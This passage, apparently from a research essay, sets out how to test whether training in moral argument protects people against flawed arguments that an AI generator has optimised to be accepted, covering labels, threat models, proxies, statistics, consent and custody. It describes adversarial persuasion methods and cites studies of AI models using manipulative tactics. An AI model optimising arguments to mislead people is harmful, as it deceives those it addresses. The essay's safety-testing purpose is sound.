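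Selection makes such mistakes more common. Suppose that 10% of the rewritten arguments have accidentally become sound, and that graduates accept 80% of sound arguments and 20% of flawed ones. If the generator keeps only arguments that a graduate has accepted, about 31% of them will be sound. The table shows how the scores change, assuming that untrained people accept 80% of sound arguments and 40% of flawed ones, and that the flawed arguments that survive selection are no more persuasive than the rest.

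| Share of "flawed" items that are really sound | Fooling rate, untrained | Fooling rate, trained | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 10% (before selection) | 44% | 26% | 0.49 |
| 31% (after selection) | 52% | 38% | 0.35 |

The trained group's fooling rate nearly doubles and the training gain falls by two fifths, even though nobody has become worse at judging arguments. A researcher who assumed the labels were correct would conclude that the generator's arguments had made much of the training ineffective.

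### The fallacy fork

There are philosophical reasons to expect this kind of drift. *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci, 2015) describes a dilemma, the "fallacy fork", for anyone who wants to identify bad arguments by their type. If we define a fallacy strictly, as an argument whose conclusion is supposed to follow with certainty or near certainty, it is clearly bad, but people hardly ever argue that way. If we loosen the definition to fit what people say, we find plenty of examples, but many of them are reasonable.

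Someone who takes a homeopathic pill for a cold and feels better three days later may conclude that the pill worked. Textbooks call this *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). But someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom, and blames the mushroom, reasons in the same way. That conclusion is sensible because mushrooms can contain toxins that cause nausea, whereas a homeopathic dilution can't have the effect its sellers claim. Readers therefore need to know something about mushrooms and homeopathy to tell the good argument from the bad one.

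Some of their other examples are closer to ethics. A child rejects her mother's warning about smoking because her mother smokes a pack a day. It would be an obvious mistake to conclude that smoking must be safe, but few children would go that far. If she only wonders whether her mother really believes the warning, her doubt is reasonable. Similarly, "feeding vegetables to a cat is bad, because it's not natural" is shorthand for a reasonable claim about what carnivores can digest, even though it looks like a textbook appeal to nature.

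Boudry and colleagues add that fallacies in their bare form would persuade hardly anyone. Speakers use subtler versions, and critics struggle to say exactly what is wrong with them because so much depends on interpretation. In a debate about a drug, someone might mention that her opponent is paid by the manufacturer. If he objects, she can reply that she was only stating a fact. Optimising a generator for acceptance would tend to favour arguments like this over bare fallacies, so the labels may be least reliable for the most persuasive arguments.

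Many readers doubted that clear fallacies are rare. Boudry (2018), in *Playing Fallacy "Gotcha!"*, reports that some wrote in about "abundant evidence" for them, and that the sceptic Steven Novella told him to get out more. But people who look for fallacies may find too many. Boudry says, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that students assigned to find real fallacies will stretch the definition if they can't find any. Reviewers who expect every argument to be flawed might do the same, so a researcher should include some sound ones.

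The fork is less of a problem for a test than for a textbook, because a researcher can write her own clear fallacies even if they are rare in real life. Also, while the four types of fallacy that Boudry and colleagues examine in detail resemble reasonable arguments, an argument that works only because a word changes meaning is always bad. However, reviewers may disagree about whether an argument depends on that change. They would probably agree about the version in which Tomas left his job, but not about the one in which he recommended Mara.

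A researcher could instead use flaws that reviewers can check against a record. A straw man argument misrepresents the view it criticises, and Boudry (2017) says the only way to settle a charge of straw-manning is to check what the person said. A test could supply the original statement with the argument. But Boudry also points out that attributing a view to someone who doesn't hold it is a false claim, not an error of reasoning. Evaluators could therefore pass the test by comparing the two texts, without judging whether the argument's reasons support its conclusion.

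### Replies from argumentation theory

Other philosophers defend the idea of a fallacy against the fork. Aikin (2016), in *A Modest Defense of Fallacy Theory*, concedes that "vanishingly few" real arguments come in textbook form. He compares fallacies to moral failings such as negligence, which is a useful category even though it takes many forms and has no sharp boundary. On his view, calling an argument a fallacy opens a discussion. If the charge is plausible, whoever gave or accepted the argument has to answer it, perhaps by adding evidence or explaining how the reasons connect to the conclusion.

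A researcher could use the same procedure to check her labels. She would state the flaw she planted and ask someone to defend the argument against that charge. The defender would have little to say for the version in which Tomas left his job for a better one, but could defend the version with the recommendation by appealing to gratitude, which would give the researcher reason to doubt her label. How well the check works depends on the defender, since a clever one may find something to say for almost any argument.

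In *Two-Tier Fallacy Theory*, Hinton and Wagemans (2025) trace the fork to names like "ad hominem" that both describe an argument and condemn it. They propose that an analyst first identify the kind of argument, without judging it, and then ask questions about it. Some questions concern the discussion, such as whether the argument addresses the topic. Others concern the reasoning, such as whether the premise is true and gives enough support, or the wording, such as whether the conclusion has more than one meaning. They call fallacies "defects, not forms" because an argument is fallacious only if it fails on one of these questions.

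In the altered argument about Tomas, the premise that he left the job is true. The analyst finds the problem by deciding what "owe" means and then asking whether the premise still supports the conclusion. If two reviewers disagree, they can at least find out which question they answer differently. The method can't always make them agree because, as Hinton and Wagemans accept, someone must often judge how strong an inference needs to be. Here, reviewers would still have to decide whether a recommendation is enough to create a duty to help.

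Another approach is to grade arguments by strength instead of dividing them sharply into fallacies and good arguments. In Persuasion's *The Fallacy Fallacy*, Boudry says there is almost always a continuum between strong and weak arguments. Hahn and Oaksford, whose work Boudry and colleagues discuss, use probability theory to estimate how strongly a reason supports a conclusion. They found that people can reliably tell good arguments from bad ones that share the same form. For a test, reviewers could rate how strongly each argument supports its conclusion, and the researcher could keep only pairs whose two versions get very different ratings. But a generator that rewrites the weak version may narrow the difference, so reviewers would have to rate the arguments again after optimisation.

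### Formal rules as a judge

If human judgement is unreliable, perhaps formal rules could decide who argued well. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built PERSUASIO, a debating platform that uses formal rules to decide who wins. It sorts what debaters write into moves such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason and conceding a point, and records the claims each side has committed to. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's original claim or withdrawing their own. If neither debater does so within the time or turn limit, the debate is a draw.

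Thirteen computer science students and nine AI set-ups based on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium took part in 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Robinson and colleagues then collected 9,702 judgements from 3,234 people, who compared pairs of excerpts and said which speaker was more persuasive.

The AI set-ups took the top nine places for perceived persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. The two set-ups that people had found most persuasive fell to 13th and 14th, while the student they had found least persuasive came 10th. The AI set-ups still had a better mean rank than the students (8.0 against 13.9), but the gap was smaller than for perceived persuasiveness (5 against 16).

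This is some evidence that people's ratings of persuasiveness are a poor guide to who can defend a position. But the formal ranking also has serious problems. Each AI system judged whether it had conceded or withdrawn a claim, so a system that refused to admit defeat could rank highly without arguing well. All the debates were on one topic, and Robinson and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between the rankings could be due to chance.

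Even with a neutral judge, the rules wouldn't produce the labels a researcher needs, because they record who gave up a claim rather than whose reasons supported it. A debater who relied on the altered argument about Tomas and never backed down could draw with someone who had pointed out the equivocation.

### Emotional language and missed fallacies

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI systems can make existing fallacies harder to spot. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from educational material and had language models write four emotional versions of each. Some versions added a personal story or a vivid image, and others replaced neutral words with loaded ones. Groups of three crowdworkers then read each argument and said which of five fallacies it contained, if any.

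People classified about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, but about 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the right fallacy in the emotional versions. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when people miss a fallacy or give it the wrong name, was 0.563 for the originals and about 14.5% lower on average for the emotional versions. The lowest score, 0.380, was for versions in which one model used loaded words. Yet people found the emotional versions only slightly more convincing, by 0.04 standard deviations.

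People may fail to identify a flaw and still distrust the argument. But the experiment included no sound arguments, so we can't tell whether people became worse at distinguishing sound arguments from flawed ones or more willing to accept emotional arguments of any quality. The models also wrote their versions from a single instruction, without learning from people's verdicts, so the experiment didn't test people against an adversary that adapts to them.

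Mislabelled arguments may also explain part of the result. Chen and colleagues told the models to keep the original reasoning, but in an earlier check of 200 outputs, the models kept the fallacy in only 89%. The main experiment used the models and strategies that had done best, so they probably removed fewer flaws. Still, if 5 or 6 of every 100 emotional versions had become sound, and people recognised this each time, that alone would account for the fall from 91% to 86%. A generator that scored better by removing the flaw would probably remove it more often.

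### Checking the labels

A researcher can protect a planted flaw by letting the generator rewrite everything except the flawed step. After optimisation, the researcher can make a second version with the original sound step restored and ask reviewers to judge both. If they accept the version with the sound step and reject the other, the flaw is probably still what makes the argument fail. If they accept both, the generator may have added support elsewhere, or the reviewers may have missed the flaw.

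Even small changes can damage an argument's reasoning. In the check by Chen and colleagues, replacing words with more vivid ones often disrupted the original reasoning, while adding a whole sentence of imagery or storytelling usually left it intact. Requiring the generator to keep a particular sentence also makes it a weaker adversary, so graduates who resist it might not resist a generator without that restriction.

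Reviewers should work independently, without a time limit, and without knowing how the researcher has labelled each argument. With more time, they would presumably miss less than Wen and colleagues' hurried evaluators did. But a generator searches for flaws that many readers overlook, so when one reviewer misses such a flaw, the others may well miss it too. If three reviewers each had a one-in-three chance of missing a flaw and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would miss it once in 27 times. With related mistakes, that could happen more often. The researcher should also not recruit graduates of the course as reviewers.

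After reviewers have given their own verdicts, the researcher could tell them where the supposed flaw is and ask whether they agree. They would then only have to check an objection, as the judge of a debate does. She should also claim that some sound arguments are flawed, to find out whether the reviewers agree with whatever she suggests.

Reviewers who are unsure may find it helpful to draw an argument map, a diagram that links each premise, written as a full sentence, to the claims it supports. Someone who maps the altered argument about Tomas has to replace "she owes the job to him" with a sentence that says what "owes" means, and the missing debt becomes obvious. But reviewers also have to write down unstated premises. A generous reviewer might add the premise that people should repay those who help them by accident, and then classify the argument as valid with a doubtful premise. Another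 might leave the gap and call it an equivocation. Reviewers would have to agree on how much to fill in before they could use their maps to settle such disagreements.

When reviewers still disagree about whether an argument is flawed, the simplest remedy is to drop it. This removes many bad labels but may also remove the strongest attacks, since an argument that divides careful reviewers is likely to fool hurried evaluators. Suppose reviewers dispute 30 of 100 supposedly flawed arguments, and graduates accept 60% of the disputed ones and 20% of the rest. The fooling rate is 32% with the disputed arguments and 20% without them. Dropping them understates the rate if they are flawed, while keeping them overstates it if they are sound, because correct verdicts are then counted as mistakes. The researcher should report both figures to show how much the result depends on the labels.

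She can also ask evaluators to say where an argument goes wrong, which shows whether they found the actual flaw. Someone who rejects the altered argument about Tomas because it seems cold, or because they dislike favours between colleagues, gets the verdict right without noticing the change in "owe". The answers also help her check her labels. If evaluators keep finding the same problem in an argument she considers sound, she should look at it again.

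This kind of scoring has drawbacks. Someone has to read and judge the answers, because an evaluator may notice a real flaw that the researcher overlooked, or notice the planted one but explain it badly. Sound arguments have no flaw to find, so the researcher still needs plain verdicts to calculate d′. A generator that learned how the scoring worked could also add an obvious but harmless slip, such as an exaggerated figure, to distract evaluators from the step that fails.

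## How should an adaptive test of trained evaluators be designed?

Once reviewers agree on which arguments are flawed, the researcher must decide how strong the AI argument generator will be and who will judge its arguments. Almost any course will look effective if the generator has no information about the training and writes each argument only once. The test is more informative if the researcher gives the generator the syllabus and a stated budget, tunes its arguments on one group of graduates, and then tries them on other graduates and on untrained people.

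### Specifying the adversary

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across threat models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes attacks by what the attacker knows, the constraints on it and the computation it needs. For a test with human evaluators, a full description also includes whether the generator sees their responses and how it uses them.

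| What to specify | An easy test | A demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the training | Only that a course took place | Syllabus, exercises and fixed pool |
| Access to responses | None | Every verdict, with confidence and reasons |
| Attack budget | One candidate per argument | Thousands of candidates and many human verdicts |
| Method of improvement | A single prompt | Human writers, selection and reinforcement learning |
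| Limits on the arguments | Short, on listed topics, no invented facts | Any length or topic, invented facts allowed |

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the main test should give the generator all the course materials. Carlini and colleagues add that an attacker must not be able to work out any remaining secret by querying the defence. The arguments in the final test can stay secret if the researcher has new ones made for each test. A generator could find a gap in the syllabus from the graduates' verdicts, so the test shouldn't depend on keeping such a gap secret.

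Some kinds of responses can be much more useful to the generator than others. Verdicts alone show which arguments worked, confidence ratings show which nearly worked, and written reasons show which flaws people noticed. Researchers should therefore report what kind of responses the generator received as well as how many. They should also count human verdicts separately from candidate arguments, because an AI system can write another thousand candidates for very little money, while another thousand verdicts might take weeks to collect.

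To improve the generator, human writers can revise arguments, a program can select the best of many candidates, or researchers can change an AI system's prompt or train the system with reinforcement learning. Carlini and colleagues advise using attacks that differ from one another, since several nearly identical ones add little. Human writers might notice a weakness that automated selection misses, so a test that uses both is stronger than one that uses two versions of the same selection procedure.

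A researcher has to measure an adversary's strength by its effect on people, because a prompt that asks for manipulation does not guarantee a strong adversary. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Google DeepMind researchers of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In conversations about public policy, the model used manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 8.8% of its responses when it had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when its instructions also called for such tactics. The extra tactics made no significant difference to how many people changed their beliefs or acted on them.

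The last part of the description sets limits on length, topic and truthfulness. Length matters because people may skim a long argument. Topic matters because an AI system may be more persuasive on some subjects than others. Akbulut and colleagues found that the AI system was most effective on financial decisions and least effective on health, and that results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. Graduates who do well on arguments about loans between siblings might do worse on arguments about euthanasia, so the test should cover the topics the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

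If the generator may invent facts, the test also measures how well people check facts. The simplest solution is to print the facts of each case above the argument and forbid the generator to add any. For the argument about Tomas, the listed facts would be that he left his job for a better one and that Mara then got it. The generator then couldn't repair the argument by adding a promise, so the researcher's labels would stay accurate. A separate test could allow invented facts, but the researcher should not combine its results with the main test's.

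### Groups and arguments

Suppose 600 people volunteer for a course on moral argument. The researcher randomly assigns 300 to that course and the other 300 to a course of the same length on another subject, such as the history of ethics. If the second group took no course, the trained group might do better only because they had spent hours concentrating on difficult texts. Fan and colleagues suggest that future studies use a more closely matched control than the video they used.

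After both courses end, she randomly divides each group of 300 into a development group and a test group of 150 each. The generator may use verdicts from the development groups but not from the test groups. She should test everyone she assigned to a course, including people who skipped parts of it, because otherwise she might compare the most motivated students of one course with average students of the other.

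The test groups then judge arguments at all four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Source of the arguments | Verdicts available to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Training items | The fixed pool | None |
| Fresh items | Same generator, new cases | None |
| Optimised against untrained people | Same generator, new cases | Untrained development group |
| Optimised against graduates | Same generator, new cases | Trained development group |

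Each person might judge 80 arguments over two sittings, with ten flawed and ten sound arguments at each of the four levels. The researcher mixes the levels at random, except that the training items come last so that recognising them can't affect how graduates judge the rest. Both optimised sets must have the same optimisation budget.

The same generator should write a sound and a flawed version of the argument for each case and optimise both for acceptance, with the same budget. If philosophers wrote the sound arguments and an AI system wrote the flawed ones, evaluators could score well by recognising AI prose. If the generator wrote both but optimised only the flawed ones, graduates might notice that the smoothest arguments tend to be wrong. Each evaluator should see only one version of each case, so that nobody can find the flaw by comparing the two.

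To look for remaining clues, the researcher can train a simple program to use the arguments' length, punctuation and most common words to guess which ones are flawed. If the program does better than chance on arguments it has not seen, evaluators might be using the same clues, and she should have the arguments rewritten.

Optimising both versions could make every argument more convincing, in which case d′ may hardly change and the harm will show up only in the fooling rate. Real opponents also often put more effort into their arguments than honest people do. Including a smaller set of unoptimised sound arguments would show how graduates cope with this imbalance.

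### Why the test needs new people

An argument can do well in development by luck, and the luck won't carry over to new readers. Suppose each of 200 flawed arguments has a 30% chance of being accepted by any graduate. Five graduates judge each argument, and the generator keeps the 20 with the most acceptances. By chance alone, those five graduates will have accepted the chosen arguments about 67% of the time, but new graduates will still accept them 30% of the time. A researcher who relied on the 67% figure would wrongly conclude that the generator had more than doubled the fooling rate.

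Testing the development group again would not solve this problem. Its members have read many of the generator's attempts and may recognise its patterns, so they could be harder to fool than other graduates. Or the generator may have adapted to peculiarities of these 150 people, which would make them easier to fool. In either case, the researcher could not learn how the course affects graduates in general.

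Researchers who simulate human behaviour take similar precautions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Manning and Horton divided a set of experimental scenarios in two. They used one part to find the instructions that made a language model predict people best, and the other to measure how well it predicted them.

### Fooling rate against budget

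A single fooling rate describes an attack at only one budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its budget, which for image classifiers is usually how much the attacker may change the picture. For arguments, the budget can be the number of candidates the generator chooses from, and the researcher can measure the fooling rate at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates. The invented figures below show why the whole curve matters.

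| Candidates per argument | Untrained people | Graduates of course A | Graduates of course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| 10 | 48% | 31% | 31% |
| 100 | 55% | 52% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 60% | 37% |

Course A looks better with one candidate, and the courses look equally good with ten. With 100, course A has lost almost all its benefit, while graduates of course B still accept far fewer flawed arguments than untrained people do. Course A may have taught warning signs that a generator can remove, while course B may have taught a way of checking the reasoning. The researcher would still need d′ at each number of candidates to rule out the possibility that graduates are just more suspicious of all arguments, including sound ones.

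Carlini and colleagues also use the curve to find faults in the attack. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, because the attacker could always ignore the extra budget. If the fooling rate falls between 100 and 1,000 candidates, the generator is probably exploiting errors in its proxy, and the researcher should treat the rate at 100 as the better estimate of the threat. They also suggest doubling the number of steps an attack takes. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not yet reached its limit. If the curve flattens, as it does for course B, this generator has little more to gain from a larger budget, though a different method might still succeed.

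Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a new attack on defences that are known to be weak. Here, that means checking how often the generator fools the untrained group. If a larger budget doesn't help it fool even untrained people, its failure against graduates is very little evidence that the course works. Another of their checks doesn't carry over to arguments. An attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed, since he can replace a cat with a dog, so an unlimited attack that fails must contain a mistake. But a flawed argument has to stay flawed, and nobody knows how many people the best possible one would fool, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the test contains a mistake.

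### How many judgments are needed?

Suppose the researcher expects untrained people to accept 30% of the flawed arguments and graduates to accept 20%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of independent judgments she needs in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

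The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.30 and p₂ = 0.20, the term in brackets is 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37, so n is 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

Judgments from the same person are not independent, because some people are generally easier to fool than others. If each person judges m flawed arguments and any two of their judgments have a correlation of ρ, the researcher must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgments per person and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so she needs about 550 judgments per group, or about 55 people.

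An adaptive test is usually meant to answer a harder question, whether training helps less against optimised arguments than against fresh ones. If graduates accept 10 percentage points fewer of the fresh arguments than untrained people do, and the two groups accept equal shares of the optimised ones, the benefit has shrunk by 10 points. The researcher has to estimate that change from four fooling rates, each with its own error, so she needs about twice as many judgments for each combination of group and argument set. Each combination then needs roughly 580 independent judgments, or 1,100 after the correction for repeated judgments. If different people judge each combination, the test needs about 440 people in total.

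She can use far fewer people by having each person judge both sets. If someone is equally gullible about fresh and optimised arguments, their gullibility cancels out when she subtracts one rate from the other. The multiplier then falls from 1.9 to 1 − ρ, or 0.9, and about 52 people per group would be enough. But people who are good at judging fresh arguments may not be equally good at judging optimised ones, in which case she would need more. Planning for 110 people in each test group would be safer, and starting with 150 would allow for dropouts.

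Measuring the training gain in d′ takes more judgments than comparing fooling rates, because d′ also depends on the share of sound arguments that people accept. If both groups accept 80% of sound arguments, a fall in the fooling rate from 30% to 20% is a gain in d′ of about 0.32. Detecting that gain takes roughly 610 flawed and 610 sound arguments per group, before any correction for repeated judgments. A researcher with 55 people in each group could therefore find a significant fall in the fooling rate without knowing whether discrimination had improved.

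The test needs enough arguments as well as enough people. Hullman and colleagues note that researchers usually want their conclusions to hold for other material of the same type, which means treating the material in the experiment as a sample from a larger population. Suppose the benefit of training varies from one argument to another with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Even with unlimited people, the researcher would then need about 36 flawed arguments in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change in the benefit. Forty or more per set would be sensible, with each person judging a random ten.

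### Three kinds of proxy

Optimising arguments directly against people takes many verdicts. If a researcher chose each of 40 flawed arguments from 100 candidates, and three graduates judged every candidate, the researcher would need 12,000 verdicts. That is 80 from every member of the trained development group, with none left for the sound arguments. Most tests will therefore need a proxy evaluator for at least part of the optimisation.

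The easiest proxy to set up is a language model instructed to answer like a person of a certain age, education and training. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published studies, in which language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. They tend to exaggerate effect sizes, and their answers vary less than people's do. In the same comparison, they reproduced only 42% of the main effects in studies of sensitive subjects such as race and gender, which suggests they may also be poor at predicting how people respond to moral arguments.

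Simulated readers can also be gullible in ways that people are not. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had a "naive" persuader only repeat that a claim was true or false. On average, this moved ordinary simulated readers further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, repetition moved a reader's score on internet censorship from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments left it almost unchanged. A generator optimised against such a reader might learn to repeat its conclusion, which would probably not persuade people who had taken a course on reasoning.

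Another option is a model fitted to psychological data. The best known is Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues further trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. According to Pirolli's *Not Even Wrong* (2025), the data included over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks. Centaur predicted people's choices better than models designed for each task, though Pirolli argues that it is a model of behaviour without cognition.

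Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which one of two options usually pays, until the other starts to pay instead. People mostly stick with an option and switch only once, so a model that always predicts they will repeat their last choice is right most of the time. But if the same model plays the task by itself, it keeps choosing the same option after the change. When Centaur played the task by itself, it also failed to switch in some runs. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people do and predicted people's choices less well than a model designed for the test.

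*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) is more favourable to models like Centaur, whose data it describes as often hard to tell from human behaviour. It still requires researchers to keep calibrating any simulator against human data it has not seen. A proxy that judges single arguments only has to predict a verdict, not play a long game, but the generator will keep giving it arguments unlike those it was fitted to, so the failure on the card-sorting test is the more worrying one.

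The third kind of proxy represents beliefs explicitly. Moore and colleagues built one from a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which changing the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. The claim that social media make people stupid, for example, might be linked to the belief that short videos reduce attention span. A language model divides each message into separate points and matches each point to the beliefs it concerns. The program then updates the probabilities, and the language model writes a reply that fits them.

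This simulated reader resisted the naive persuader. A language model rated how human-like the conversations were, and its average score was 81 out of 100 for this reader, 80 for real people and about 64 for the ordinary simulated readers. The results were less decisive when Moore and colleagues compared each simulator's final beliefs with those of real people who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network-based reader and 0.145 for the others. They treat this as a pilot result.

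A network could in principle represent what a course on equivocation teaches. In the argument about Tomas, an untrained reader might go from "Mara owes the job to him" to "Mara has a debt to him", and then to "Mara should help him move". For someone who had taken the course, the first link would be much weaker. But somebody would have to build a network for every case, and the generator might switch to a flaw that the network doesn't represent. The existing simulator also models whether people believe a conclusion, but a person can believe that Mara should help Tomas move while rejecting the argument for it.

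### Checking a proxy against people

The researcher needs to know how well the proxy predicts which flawed arguments people will accept, separately for graduates and untrained people, because its accuracy on ordinary arguments is a poor guide to its usefulness. She should compare its accuracy on flawed arguments with how accurately one person's verdicts predict another's, as Wen and colleagues did for their rule about computer programs. She should repeat the check on arguments from late in the optimisation, because the proxy may have become less accurate by then.

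She should also check whether the proxy reproduces the differences between people. Moore and colleagues tracked the beliefs of 84 people through conversations with an AI persuader. About half barely changed their views, while the rest changed them a lot early on and then partly returned to where they started, so a proxy that always shifted by the average amount would resemble neither group.

The most direct way to check the proxy is to show people two sets of flawed arguments, one chosen by the proxy and one chosen at random from the same candidates. If people accept both equally often, the proxy isn't helping. The researcher can add a third set, chosen from the same number of candidates using real graduates' verdicts, and test all three on new graduates. If the third set fools the new graduates much more often than the proxy's set, the proxy is missing weaknesses that a better adversary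 could find.

A weak proxy makes the graduates look more resistant than they are. In the toy model, graduates accept 23% of flawed arguments before any selection. If the generator chooses the best of 100 candidates using a proxy whose scores correlate at 0.5 with graduates' judgement, the fooling rate rises to 69%. With a correlation of 0.1 and everything else unchanged, it rises only to 31%. A researcher using the weaker proxy might report that graduates withstood a hundred attempts per argument, when the generator had mostly selected arguments that fooled the proxy.

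But proxies can also make people look more gullible than they are, if a researcher measures how often the proxy itself is fooled. According to Fan and colleagues, OpenAI reported that an AI agent got money from another AI system in up to 57% of attempts, while a similar agent persuaded only 32.4% of their own untrained participants. The two errors don't cancel out, so the final test should use people even if the optimisation did not. Hullman and colleagues similarly consider simulations useful for deciding what to test on people, but distinguish this from using them in place of people to confirm a result.

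If the researcher can't afford enough human verdicts, she can combine them with proxy verdicts using what Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. Suppose a proxy accepts 35% of 2,000 flawed arguments. Graduates judge a random 300 of these and accept 28%, while the proxy accepts 36% of the same 300. The proxy's acceptance rate is about 8 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 27%.

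The researcher has to make this correction separately for trained and untrained people. A proxy can be right about 90% of individual verdicts and still give a badly wrong estimate of the gain if it makes more mistakes about one group than the other. The correction also applies only to the arguments she has, so it can't show what a generator would have produced with a better proxy.

### Consent and debriefing

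Participants should know before they start that some of the arguments are flawed, that an AI system may have written them to be convincing, and that they can leave at any time. Telling them this does little damage to the experiment, because their task is already to judge whether arguments are sound. Akbulut and colleagues had to conceal more. They invented investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups, and let participants think they could give up part of their bonus to support these. They did so partly because causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible.

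A strong warning about a deceptive AI system could make people reject more arguments of every kind, so both groups should read the same description. The researcher should also choose cases in which a mistaken belief would do little damage, such as an argument about helping a friend move house rather than one about whether a sick person should stop treatment. However, she will then learn less about how people judge arguments when much is at stake.

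A debriefing should show participants every flawed argument they accepted and explain the flaw. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. A quiz would be useful here too, since participants might read that an argument is flawed and still believe it. The researcher could ask them to explain the flaw in their own words. After the test, the researcher could also offer the untrained group the moral argument course.

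Debriefing a graduate in a development group teaches her how the generator fooled her, so her later verdicts no longer show what the course alone achieves. Delaying the debriefing until the end of the project would avoid this but could leave her misled for months. It is better to use each graduate in one short round, debrief her the same day and bring in new graduates for the next round. This uses up graduates faster, so the researcher may have to recruit more or rely more on a proxy.

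### Stopping rules

The researcher should fix the optimisation budget and the number of participants in advance. If she checks the results five times as they come in and stops as soon as they are statistically significant, her chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 14%. Stopping the optimisation as soon as the graduates do well would be just as misleading, because she would be choosing the budget that favours the course.

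For safety, she might end the optimisation if reviewers find that the generator is inventing facts or exploiting someone's personal circumstances, if participants become distressed, or if many still believe a flawed argument after the debriefing. She could also stop once graduates do no better than chance on the optimised arguments, because she would then know that the course does not protect them from this adversary, and a more deceptive generator would teach her little. An independent ethics committee should approve these rules beforehand and have the power to end the study.

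### Custody of the generator

A successful test produces an AI system that can mislead people trained to avoid being misled. Computer security researchers would normally publish such a system. Carlini and colleagues urge the release of code and trained models so that others can find mistakes, and mention a team that spent five times as long rebuilding published defences as testing them. But they mainly want the defence released. Here the defence consists of people who have taken a course, so other researchers need the course itself to repeat the test.

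The researcher can therefore publish the teaching materials, a description of the adversary, the scoring code and the anonymous verdicts from the final test, along with some of the arguments and explanations of their flaws. She can keep the optimised generator on a secure system, record who uses it, let outside researchers run approved tests there, and set a date for deleting it.

The proxy needs the same protection, because a program that predicts which flawed arguments graduates will accept could help someone build a new generator without the original. Moore and colleagues, who published their simulator, acknowledge that accurate models of persuasion could help people manipulate others more effectively. They recommend that anyone who uses such models for optimisation restrict the permitted strategies, keep people in charge and test for deception.

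Restricting access to the generator makes it hard for outsiders to check whether it was as strong as the researcher says. She could invite a second team to attack the same course with its own generator, under the same five-part description. If the two generators fool graduates about equally often, readers have some reason to trust the result without access to either system. If the second team's generator fools them much more often, the first test underestimated the threat.

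## Does repeated training and attack produce lasting resistance?

After graduates take an adaptive test, the researcher can add lessons on the flaws they missed. The generator can then search for flaws that the new lessons don't cover, and the cycle can repeat. No published experiment seems to have tried this with people judging arguments. The closest evidence comes from contests between AI systems and from a study in which expert human persuaders practised against the AI that had beaten them.

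### The evaluators move first

After a course, graduates will mostly keep judging arguments the way they were taught until someone teaches them something new, but the generator can learn how they judge arguments and adapt to it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader picks a strategy and a follower who knows that strategy picks the best reply. The leader should therefore judge each strategy by the damage the best reply to it would do.

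Suppose a graduate of the course has time for only one check per argument. She can check whether a key word changes meaning, whether a premise is false, or whether the argument leaves out an important fact. Assume that every flawed argument has exactly one of these flaws and that the right check always finds it. If the course taught her always to check the words, a generator given the syllabus can leave out a fact and fool her every time. If the course taught her to pick a check at random, the generator will fool her two times in three, whichever flaw it uses. If she has time for two different checks picked at random, it will fool her one time in three.

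Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) use the same idea in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* to work out when a person can trust a claim from a much more capable AI system. In their example, an AI system says a conference schedule has no conflicts. If the schedule must meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, she has at least a 1 in 20 chance of exposing a bad schedule, however cleverly the system argues for it. She can calculate that chance because she has a complete list of requirements, but nobody has such a list of the ways a moral argument can fail. A generator may therefore be able to find a flaw that no check on the graduate's list would catch.

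Kirchner and colleagues analysed a game of this kind between two AI models, a prover that writes solutions to mathematics problems and a verifier that judges them. They proved that the game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy, only if an honest prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts all of these and rejects every wrong solution. But the proof assumes that the prover can write any possible solution, and training real models may never reach equilibrium, so we don't know whether repeated rounds would produce such a verifier.

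### Three ways the race could go

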